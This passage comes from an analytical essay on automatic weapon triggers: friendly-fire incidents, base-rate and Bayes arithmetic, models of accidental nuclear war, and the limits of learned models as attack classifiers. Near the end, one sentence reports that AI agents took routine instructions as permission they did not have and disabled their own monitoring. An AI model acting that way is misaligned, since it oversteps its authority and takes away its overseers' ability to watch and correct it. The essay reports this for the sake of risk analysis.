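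Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The missing answer to the radio query was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Tornado's encrypted identification system probably had a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded that code.

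The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring unit. The board believed this might explain the missing codes. This arrangement also left the crew without the wider air picture, which would probably have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

A person could have prevented the shot by waiting, since the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had in effect taught Patriot crews automation bias by training them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding is probably fair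 to the crew, but it means the rules permitted the mistake.

Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery responded to a false track of a ballistic missile and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had been keeping their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything fired. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched. Leaving the launchers on standby would have prevented this, but the officer seems not to have realised that once they were ready, the system could fire without another human decision.

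Aircraft have still been mistaken for missiles since the Patriot reforms of that period. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis had been firing real missiles and drones at the ships that day.

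### The Phalanx and the battleship

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the American battleship USS Missouri. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down (Naval History and Heritage Command, *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*).

Later that day, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the shore and warned the other ships that a second missile was probably coming. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri's crew launched chaff, which came down between the battleship and the frigate USS Jarrett. Jarrett's crew had already set their Phalanx gun to engage automatically. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and some rounds hit Missouri. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes this sequence and cites an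 official Navy statement that the damage was superficial.

The gun was set to fire at any radar contact its computer classed as an incoming missile, and a friendly ship's decoy met that condition. Jarrett's crew could have kept the gun out of automatic mode, but a real missile had attacked the group only hours before, and they had just heard that another was on its way. Once the gun had locked on, they probably had no time to intervene. Missouri's chaff was a sensible precaution too. Each crew acted reasonably, but their combined responses to some smoke led to gunfire.

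Accounts differ on the timing. Wikiwand's *USS Jarrett*, an encyclopedia entry, places the burst during the real Silkworm attack and reports that four rounds hit Missouri from two or three miles away, injuring nobody. The War Zone's more detailed chronology is probably right. In both versions, the trigger could not distinguish a missile from a friendly ship's attempt to avoid one.

### Machine guns that looked like rockets

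Shortly before midnight on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel fired at machine-gun rounds that the system had mistaken for rockets heading towards the community of Zikim. The gunfire came from a live-fire exercise held by Hamas, which ruled Gaza. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, put the figure at about 20. Each interceptor cost around $50,000. The launches set off sirens, and thousands of people ran to shelters.

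The system was set to fire when a track behaved like a rocket heading for a populated area. Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, who commanded Israel's air defences, said that the gunfire had looked like a ballistic missile "in every way". The military had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border.

It isn't entirely clear whether the batteries launched on their own. Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reports that Haimovitch spoke of "five seconds to decide", and The Jewish Press described the launch as the operators' choice. A person could presumably have held fire, and the army knew about the exercise, but five seconds leaves little time to do more than accept what a screen shows.

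Haimovitch denied that anyone had made an error, and he had a good case arithmetically. Suppose ten wasted interceptors cost $500,000 (*W*) and a rocket hitting a house in Zikim would do $10 million of harm (*L*). Firing is then worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds *W* / (*W* + *L*), which is 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%. The batteries should therefore fire even if nineteen alarms in twenty are false.

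The calculation leaves out some harms. Gross points out that people who hear too many false sirens may ignore a real one, and a battery that has emptied its launchers at machine-gun fire has fewer interceptors for rockets. Still, no plausible correction for these harms makes the 2018 launch look reckless. The same calculation gave a very different result for the Patriot crew, because a wrong shot could kill two friendly airmen.

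### The crew that could not reach its command

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the United States to hit back. About four hours later, the Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

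The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made mobile launcher with its own radars. Unlike the Phalanx burst, this shot was fired by a person. The case still matters because the operator fired without an answer from his command.

The fullest outside reconstruction is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which relies partly on Iran's investigation for the timings. The launcher's direction display was off by 105 degrees, so the airliner, which was climbing away from the airport to the south-east, would have appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. At 6:13:56 a.m. the operator probably took it for a cruise missile. Twenty-three seconds later, by Iran's account, he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message never got through. He fired twenty seconds after that, and again half a minute later.

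Under his orders, an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no command to fire was "not authorised to fire", according to the Iranian investigation quoted by OPSGROUP, an aviation information service. Losing contact should therefore have stopped him from firing, whereas on the six boats it helps to unlock the weapons.

Firing therefore required both a hostile target and an order, but the operator had only his own mistaken identification. He could have prevented the attack by obeying his instructions. Missile specialists told the Canadian investigators that even after launch he could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off the radar guidance. Janes reported that the coordination centre had cleared the flight for take-off about four minutes before, so it could also have helped if the message had arrived. Nine flights had left the same airport earlier that night, giving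 his commanders many chances to notice that the launcher was showing aircraft in the wrong place.

Why he fired is harder to establish. An Iranian general later said that the air-defence network had repeatedly warned of incoming cruise missiles, and that fingers were "hovering over buttons". An operator who already expected an attack may have taken a dead line as more evidence of one. The Canadian investigators found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack, and thought an overloaded network more likely. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to call, because Iran withheld the launcher's recordings. They also rejected Iran's attempt to put nearly all the blame on him. Senior officials had left the airspace open while placing missile crews on high alert beside an international airport.

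PS752 suggests that keeping a person in the loop is not always safer. Software that refused to launch without a code from the coordination centre would have saved everyone on board, but it would also have left the launcher unable to fire if an enemy had cut its line to the centre before attacking.

### Drones that lose their link

Small attack drones commonly lose contact with their operators. The operator usually steers by video sent over a radio link, which is weakest near the target, where the drone is flying low and the enemy has placed jammers. One solution is to let the operator mark the target on the video while the link still works. If the link then fails, onboard software keeps the marked object in the centre of the image and steers the drone into it.

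Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described a version of this after its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. It said that some of its drones lost their signal and continued under AI control along preplanned routes, and that their warheads detonated when they reached their assigned targets. The SBU had reasons to advertise its technology, so its account warrants some caution, but such drones are well capable of what it described.

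Much less depends on the loss-of-contact condition here than in the boats' rule, because a person has already ordered the attack and chosen the target. The lost signal only lets the drone finish. If a hill, rather than a jammer, blocks the radio, the drone still hits the bomber it was sent to hit. But once contact is lost, nobody can call off the attack if, for example, a school bus pulls up next to the target.

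Designers can widen the rule in small steps. They might first let a drone that loses its marked target look for it again nearby, then let it accept anything of the same type, then let it search a whole area for vehicles. By the last step, a drone that loses contact gains the authority to choose whom to attack, which nobody had exercised while the link worked. An enemy that jams the radio then helps to switch that authority on.

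### What the defences save, and whom they can hit

These mistakes are few compared with the attacks that the same kinds of weapon have stopped. The Israeli military credited Iron Dome with a success rate of 90% in May 2021. If the system had waited for someone to confirm each rocket, many more would have landed on houses. Removing automatic modes from the weapons that defend ships and towns under missile attack would almost certainly cause more deaths than it prevented.

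Interceptors carry explosives that can injure people on the ground. On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a blast in a residential area of Bahrain injured 32 people. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* concluded that a Patriot interceptor had flown low over the neighbourhood and that its warhead was the more likely cause. An American crew probably operated the battery, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but told Reuters (2026) that it had intercepted a drone and saved lives. It is not publicly known whether the battery was in an automatic mode.

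In the same war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets on the night of 1 March, Washington time. All six crew members ejected safely, CENTCOM confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Early rumours blamed a Patriot battery, as in the Tornado shootdown. But video of the engagement points to a Kuwaiti fighter firing at close range, according to Newdick (2026) in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. The US military had not publicly confirmed that version when AVweb published *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. If that version is right, a pilot close enough to see the aircraft made the same mistake three times with no automatic trigger involved, so human judgement is not a reliable standard for assessing automatic weapons.

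### Interception and retaliation

After Iron Dome launched interceptors in the 2018 incident, Israeli tanks retaliated by shelling two Hamas positions in northern Gaza, although nobody had fired a rocket. Gross suggests that the army may have believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. People ordered the tank fire, and they seem to have acted on the same false alarm that triggered the batteries.

An interceptor targets the object that triggered it, so when the evidence is wrong there is often nothing to destroy, which is why the interceptors hit nothing. The Tornado and PS752 were exceptions, because the object was a real aircraft with people on board. A retaliatory weapon targets a place that someone has associated with the enemy. That place is there whether or not anyone has attacked, so false evidence doesn't make the weapon miss, and the shells hit real positions.

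Interception also doesn't require knowing who attacked. HMS Gloucester's crew could shoot down the Silkworm missile without knowing which Iraqi unit had launched it, or even whether Iraq had. A machine that retaliates has to identify the attacker, which Phalanx and Iron Dome aren't designed to do.

The argument from speed also mostly fails for retaliation. A ship's crew may lose the ship if they wait ten seconds, but the Israeli tank commanders could have waited until morning and found out that there had been no rockets. Waiting carried almost no risk, so *L* in the formula was close to zero, while *W* included the lives of anyone in the positions. Almost no alarm would have been reliable enough to justify firing at once. Retaliation is urgent only when the means of retaliating may not survive, which is a concern for missiles in silos but not for most armies most of the time.

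Mistaken retaliation is also more likely than mistaken interception to provoke the other side. A government that loses a missile to an interceptor has suffered no new injury, and even an interceptor launched by mistake gives nobody a reason to shoot if it hits nothing. But mistaken retaliation is a real attack, and if the other side has automated its response, its system would correctly detect that attack and fire back.

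Return fire at a gun that is still shooting falls between the two. It protects the defender by stopping the next shot, and the track of the incoming shell is evidence of where to aim. But the gun may have a crew, and it may stand beside a hospital. The six boats could stay fairly close to self-defence if their rule let them fire only at a vessel that was firing on them, and only while it kept firing. If the rule lets them fire on every ship of the same navy in the strait, the short time available to defend a boat no longer justifies most of the attacks the rule allows.

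## How often a trigger for a rare event fires by mistake

Sensor faults are uncommon, but attacks are far rarer, so most alarms from even a very good sensor can be false. The share of alarms that are real depends on how often attacks happen, how often the sensor detects one, and how often it raises an alarm when there is none.

Bayes' rule combines these three numbers. It takes every occasion on which the alarm sounds and works out on what share of them an attack is really happening. As a formula,

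P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)].

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability of an attack given that the alarm has sounded. This is the *p* to compare with *W* / (*W* + *L*) when deciding whether to fire. P(attack) is the base rate, the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the sensor.

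### A worked example

In a hypothetical crisis, the chance of a real attack in any hour is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000. Over a billion such hours, there would be 10,000 attacks.

1. With one sensor, 99% of the 10,000 attacks raise an alarm, which makes 9,900 real alarms. One hour in 10,000 also brings a false alarm, which makes about 100,000. The share of real alarms is 9,900 / (9,900 + 100,000), or about 9%.
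2. Now add a second, fully independent sensor of the same quality, and fire only if both raise an alarm. Both catch an attack 99% × 99% = 98.01% of the time, which makes 9,801 real alarms. Both give a false alarm in the same hour with a chance of 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, which makes 10. The share is 9,801 / 9,811, or about 99.9%.
3. Suppose instead that 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also trip the second, because the two have a common cause. That adds 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 false alarms, to the 10 coincidences. The share falls to 9,801 / (9,801 + 1,010), or about 91%.
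4. Finally, suppose an enemy also forges both signals with a chance of 1 in 100,000 an hour. That adds 10,000 forged alarms. The share falls to 9,801 / (9,801 + 1,010 + 10,000), or about 47%.

Under the boat planners' 90% threshold, the second version would pass, the third would barely pass, and the first and fourth would fail.

The single sensor is right in about 99.99% of all hours, even though 91% of its alarms are false. Because attacks are so rare, a sensor that never raised an alarm would also be right in 99,999 hours out of 100,000. Operators will mostly remember the hours without an alarm, and Falcone and colleagues warn that a system which often and correctly reports "no attack" can convince people that it is more accurate than it is.

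Nearly all the improvement in the second version comes from assuming that the sensors err independently. A 1% overlap makes joint false alarms about a hundred times more common. According to a summary in *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, similarly argued in 1987 that redundant sensors are very unlikely to err together unless they share a way of failing. A third sensor would not help with the remaining false alarms if the same fault could trip it too.

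Forgery limits how much extra sensors can help. If forged attacks are as common as real ones and the forger can fool every sensor, no number of sensors will raise the share of real alarms above about half. If forgery is a hundred times less likely, the share returns to about 90%. The share therefore depends heavily on how likely forgery is, which engineers cannot measure by testing their equipment.

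Impact triggers also have a base-rate problem, because large natural explosions are much more frequent than nuclear attacks. Barrett reports that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. In October 1990 US satellites detected an asteroid explosion over the Pacific that looked like it might be nuclear, and the Department of Defense took months to establish what it was. Such a blast would matter only if it happened in the wrong place, and it should not set off a radioactivity sensor.

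### Small risks over many years

If a machine has a probability *p* of firing by mistake in a year, it gets through that year without a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. It gets through *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one mistaken firing is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a trigger has a 1% chance of firing by mistake each year, the chance that it does so at least once is 9.6% over ten years and 39.5% over fifty. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. Engineers who fix a fault after a false alarm lower the yearly chance, but a software update may raise it again.

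The same formula can be applied by the hour to show how much the risk of a mistake depends on arming. The table gives the chance of at least one mistaken firing for each version of the worked example.

| Trigger | Armed for a 30-day crisis | Armed all year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 7% | 58% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.0007% | 0.009% |
| Two sensors with a common cause | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| The same two sensors, with forgery | 0.8% | 9% |

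In the last three versions, a state that leaves its trigger armed all year for convenience takes on about twelve times as much risk as one that arms it for a month. It gains little by doing so if attacks hardly ever come outside a crisis. The all-year figure for forgery may be too high, since an enemy has less reason to forge an attack in calm times.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considered exposing an enemy to a 1% risk of disaster for every week that it refused a demand. He noted that the enemy must be able to comply quickly, or the accumulated risk would become intolerable. Over a year, the total risk would reach 41%. An armed trigger creates the same kind of risk for both sides, but there is no demand the enemy can meet to end it.

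### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the average number of attacks the machine prevents each year, *K* the harm from one of them, *f* the average number of mistaken firings each year, and *W* the harm from one of those. The machine does more good than harm if

*a* × *K* > *f* × *W*.

Iron Dome passes this test easily because *W* is small. For nuclear retaliation, *W* and *K* are probably about equal, since a mistaken launch would provoke a nuclear strike in return. An automated system would then pass only if it prevented more attacks than it started.

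The machine's benefit is limited to the attacks it prevents beyond those the next best arrangement would have prevented. Suppose that without any provision for the president's death, the yearly chance of a nuclear attack would be 1%. Officers with advance orders would cut it to 0.6%, and a machine to 0.5%. The machine lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage points more than the officers, so if *W* equals *K*, its mistaken firings must exceed theirs by less than one per thousand years for it to be the better choice.

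Experience cannot establish a rate that low. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) calculated that 37 years without an accidental US-Russian nuclear war rule out only a yearly risk above 8%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. By the same method, a government would need about 3,000 years without a mistake to rule out a yearly risk above 0.1%. It would instead have to rely on tests of components and a model of how they might fail together, and a common cause of failure is easiest to miss in that model.

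Schelling argued, however, that once a state has reduced the danger from false alarms below some level, reducing it further creates other, greater dangers.

### Why thresholds drop in a crisis

An alarm during a crisis is more likely to be real than the same alarm on a quiet day, because the base rate of attacks is higher. If the chance of an attack in the worked example rose to 1 in 10,000 an hour, half of a single sensor's alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 91% would be. But a base rate of 1 in 1,000 an hour implies that an attack within thirty days is more likely than not, which is a strong assumption for leaders to make before any alarm.

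Leaders may also demand less certainty before they act. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how likely an enemy attack has to be before striking first looks better than waiting. He called this probability the critical risk. In terms of losses, it is

(loss from striking first − loss if there is no war) / (loss from being struck first − loss if there is no war).

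Suppose a country would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, and 80 if it struck first itself, because many enemy missiles would survive to retaliate. If it would lose nothing in peace, the critical risk is 80%. This is the same threshold as *W* / (*W* + *L*), where *W* is the 80 lost in an unnecessary war and *L* is the 20 saved by striking first. If the enemy's missiles were easy to destroy, the country might lose only 20 by striking first, and the critical risk would fall to 20%. Ellsberg pointed out that an attack could then look rational on the ambiguous evidence that every warning system occasionally produces.

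A crisis can lower the threshold even if neither side moves its missiles. Suppose peace now means a humiliating retreat, which counts as a loss of 40. The critical risk then falls from 80% to (80 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 67%.

If Red thinks Blue might strike out of fear, Red has more reason to strike first, which gives Blue more reason to be afraid. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament. The danger depends on how much a country gains by acting quickly. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that if a country gains nothing by striking an hour sooner and loses nothing by waiting an hour, it can wait for better evidence. Its enemy knows this and can relax a little too. Both sides are therefore less nervous and better protected against false alarms when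 a country's forces can survive an attack than when they depend on warning.

American procedures similarly let fear of an attack count towards confirming one. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning its assessment of how likely an attack was, and needed positive indications from only two of them for high confidence. In a severe crisis, tension could count as one of the two, so an alarm from a single sensor was enough. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. High confidence would be misplaced in the worked example, where an alarm from one sensor has only a 9% chance of being real even though the base rate already allows for a crisis.

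A machine does not get frightened, which is a fair argument for letting one apply a threshold that people chose in calmer times. But someone still has to arm the machine, probably during a crisis, and may be able to lower the threshold at the same time.

Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He wanted governments to restrain the decisions as well as prevent the accidents. With automatic retaliation, the government makes the decision before the accident happens, so the trigger is the only remaining restraint on retaliation.

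### Two armed systems facing each other

Suppose Blue and Red have both armed automatic systems, and Blue's system mistakes an accident for an attack and fires. Red's sensors now detect a real attack. Their readings match because the missiles are real, and a check for forgery finds none. Red's system fires in return, and Blue's system registers that launch as confirmation that Blue is under attack. Blue's mistaken launch was a true trigger for Red, so both systems follow their rules after the first error.

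Either side can start an exchange by mistake, so the risks roughly add. If each machine has a 1% chance a year of firing by mistake, the pair has about a 2% chance a year of starting an exchange, and a 63% chance over fifty years. Better sensors reduce the chance of the first mistake, but they also make the other side's reply more certain once that mistake happens.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) describes and criticises Bernard Bereanu's model of such a loop. In the model, a false alarm in the American warning system sets off the American launch system, which sets off the Soviet warning system, which sets off the Soviet launch system. Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, objected that people stood between warning and launch in the real system. That was a good objection in 1985, but the model would be roughly accurate if both sides' systems were automatic.

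The loop of attack and reply can stop early. A trigger that waits for an impact would not fire if a missile failed in flight. A reply limited to the boat that fired would end when that boat sank, while a reply against a whole fleet would give many more machines a real attack to respond to.

Switching the systems off is also difficult. Schelling noticed that two countries on extraordinary alert may each be afraid to relax first, because the other could then attack. Both countries' systems could therefore easily stay armed well after both governments wanted the crisis to end. Schelling also thought false alarms were more likely during such an alert.

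### What the published models estimate

Nobody has published a well-founded estimate for two automatic nuclear systems, but several researchers have modelled accidental nuclear war with people making the final decision. These models break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman explains that this method can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, though he sees significant difficulties in extending it from nuclear power plants to deterrence.

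Marsh's model shows how much can depend on one assumption. From NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983, she derived a rate of about one serious false alarm a year. If the United States launched on a warning from one type of sensor, and the president always chose to retaliate, an accidental war could therefore come after about a year. She then required false alarms from satellites and radars to occur within 27 minutes of each other, so that they overlapped long enough for a retaliatory launch. If the alarms are independent, that happens about once in 19,467 years.

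That reassuring number comes from treating the two types of sensor as independent. If 1% of the yearly false alarms affected both, an overlap would happen about once a century.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from warning to launch and concluded that a serious crisis would push both superpowers towards launch on warning. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, they estimated about a 50% chance that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur during a lengthy crisis. The estimate applies only to such a crisis, so it is not a yearly risk.

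The danger in this kind of model is an alarm that officers cannot explain before time runs out. In the version that Barrett and colleagues later used, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to resolve one. Suppose *y* is 3.5 minutes and a thirty-day crisis produces 21 minor alarms, which matches the rate in NORAD's busiest year in the records. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm is then about 7% with 20 minutes to decide, about 60% with 11 minutes, and over 99% with 5 minutes. Small differences in the assumed missile flight time can therefore change the estimate from a modest risk to a near certainty.

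Marsh's two criticisms of earlier work by Sennott and Crissey also apply to this approach. Sennott and Crissey counted routine investigations of possible threats as false alarms, though these investigations had increased partly because sensors had become more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. They also assumed that an unresolved alarm would lead automatically to retaliation. The second criticism would no longer apply if a state automated retaliation.

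In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies: launch on impact, on attack assessment, under attack and on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond because equipment had failed or the attack had destroyed part of the force. Their model includes the steps for authorising a launch and what they call a very crude analysis of which forces would survive. Including both errors makes this a fairer test of automatic retaliation than a model that counts only accidental strikes, which will always favour waiting.

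The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues covers the most ground. It is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. For an accidental war, a mistaken sign of attack must appear, officers must judge it serious enough to bring in the country's leader, and the leader must decide to launch. The model multiplies a rate of false alarms by the probability of each later step, then adds up the separate routes to war. It has these main inputs:

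- between 43 and 255 lower-level alarms a year, and either none or two serious ones, from the same NORAD records;
- a yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6%, most likely 2%, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days;
- a probability that a leader would launch on a serious false alarm, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. The average result was a 2% chance of accidental war each year, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. If the yearly risk stayed constant for fifty years, the chance of at least one accidental war would be about 1% at the low end of that range, 36% at the median and 97% at the high end.

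Part of this spread comes from the choice of model. About half the average risk arises in calm periods. If leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. The risk also depends on how long leaders have to decide. The median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

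The alarm counts also cover only seven years, and Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The model assumes that Russian warning systems behave like American ones. It treats most events as independent, including the timing of a terrorist nuclear attack, though a terrorist might deliberately attack during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues think that some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the model may still underestimate the total risk because it omits many possible failures.

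Other estimates do little to narrow the range. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or just over 1% a year if spread evenly. This is similar to Barrett's median, but the similarity does not confirm either figure because Lundgren also includes crises and conventional wars that lead to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, lists 14 interrelated scenarios, which shows how much a model of false alarms leaves out.

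The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, which is also the input that automatic retaliation would change. For an event that has never happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use a range of probabilities whose average is 1 / (*n* + 2). They found no case of a leader facing a serious false alarm during a US-Russian crisis, so *n* is 0 and the average chance of a launch is 1/2. For calm periods they found one case, the Norwegian rocket, so the average is 1/3. These numbers mostly reflect a lack of evidence, since few people would expect a president to start a nuclear war in response to half of all false alarms.

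A machine that fired at the same point would make a launch certain. Using the model's averages, that would double the risk in a crisis and triple it in calm periods. But if a real leader would launch on only one in a hundred serious false alarms, the machine would make an accidental war about a hundred times more likely.

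## AI models as judges of whether an attack has happened

According to the more detailed accounts, Perimeter applied a fixed rule that required both signs of nuclear explosions and no contact with the General Staff. Anyone who reads that rule can work out what would satisfy it.

To build a learned model, engineers collect many sensor readings and label each one "attack" or "no attack". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, possibly billions of them, until its answers match the labels. When new readings arrive, the model turns them into a score between 0 and 1, and the weapon fires if the score passes a threshold, perhaps 0.95.

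AI models are attractive as judges because they can use context. If a fuel leak blows up a patrol's relay boat, a fixed rule registers only a shock and a lost connection. A model could also consider that the fuel gauge had been falling for an hour, that radar showed no other vessel in range, and that the shock wave started inside the hull. An engineer could write a rule about fuel gauges, but only after thinking of fuel leaks, whereas a model can respond to a combination of readings that nobody anticipated.

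People who let a learned model decide whether an attack has happened cannot say exactly what they have authorised. The designers set the threshold, but the model's internal numbers together determine which readings score above it, and no one can work out the condition by reading those numbers. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the British board of inquiry could look up the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and explain why they were too broad. If a learned model had classified the aircraft, the board could have tested it on thousands of flight paths and found examples that it labelled as missiles, but still could not have stated the condition they met. A commander who arms such a system can likewise test it beforehand but cannot state exactly what will trigger it.

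A model is also harder to correct than a fixed rule, because retraining it on fuel leaks can change how it scores gunfire. An engineer can add a line about fuel gauges to a rule without changing the other lines.

The operators of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can tell it in plain English to fire only if another vessel has deliberately attacked. But the model's internal numbers still determine what counts as "deliberately" in a particular case. Such models can also read too much into their instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission they did not have, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

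### Learning from attacks that never happened

A model can be trained to recognise rockets from real examples, since militants in Gaza have fired thousands of them. No warning system has ever recorded a nuclear attack, so a model trained only on real nuclear warning records would learn to classify every case as "no attack", and it would be right about every case in those records.

Designers therefore have to simulate attacks based on their own guesses about how an enemy would behave. Petrov doubted his satellites partly because he expected a real attack to involve many missiles. If the designers expected the same, the model would learn to dismiss a small salvo, including one aimed at the leadership. If they instead worried about a single high-altitude explosion meant to disable electronics, the model might learn to treat a Norwegian research rocket as the start of a war.

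The model could also learn to recognize simulated data instead of attacks. If all the attacks in its training data are simulated and all the quiet hours are real, it can get a perfect score this way, perhaps by relying on the lower background noise in simulated signals. It would then classify a real attack as a quiet hour, because the data would be real. Designers can avoid this by simulating the quiet hours as well, but then the model learns nothing from real data.

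The false alarm of November 1979 shows the opposite failure. When the test data reached the live display, a model trained on NORAD's simulated attacks would probably have rated an attack as almost certain, because the data matched what it was trained to detect. It could have checked the display against the sensors, as the officers did, only if someone had given it the sensor data separately.

Training on simulated attacks can also make a model's scores too high. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 0.9, nine in ten really are attacks. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet hours, and it learns to tell them apart well. Its scores will be far too high in use because real attacks are so rare. If there is one attack in 100,000 hours, a score of 0.999 means the chance of an attack is only about 1%. Engineers can correct for this if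 they know how rare attacks are, but they can only guess, and the right guess changes in a crisis. They also cannot check the corrected score against real attacks, since there are none.

A model that can answer only "attack" or "no attack" must choose one even when the readings resemble nothing it has learned. Most of the famous false alarms came from such readings. Nobody had prepared the Thule radar for echoes from the moon, or the Soviet satellites for sunlight reflected off high clouds at a particular angle. Designers can add a third answer, "unrecognised", which would probably have caught some of these cases. But the first real nuclear attack would also differ from anything the model had received from real sensors, so the more readily the model labels strange events "unrecognised", the more likely it is to give the real attack the same label.

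### How steady the current models are

Most of the recent evidence on reliability concerns general-purpose models that handle text and images. The tests below show how the strongest available models err, including those an intelligence analyst would probably consult. However, none of the tests involved judging whether an attack had happened, and a dedicated warning system might well use a narrower model trained on radar or infrared data.

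*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is how little a model's answer varies when someone reruns the same prompt, from perturbation stability, which is how little it varies when someone changes a detail that should not matter. A model used as a trigger needs both. It should give the same answer if it gets the same readings a minute later, or if the only change is a ship's name.

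In November 2026, Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, written in families of four close variants (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text. The questions are harder on AI than a random sample would be, because Kelly and colleagues looked for ones where a failure would be surprising.

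The fall from 97% to 86% is close to what independent errors would produce. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, are all right 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%. This suggests that most of the errors are scattered, so a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it right on the next try. Scattered errors are better for a trigger than consistent ones, because designers could run the model several times on slightly altered inputs and let the weapon fire only if every answer agreed.

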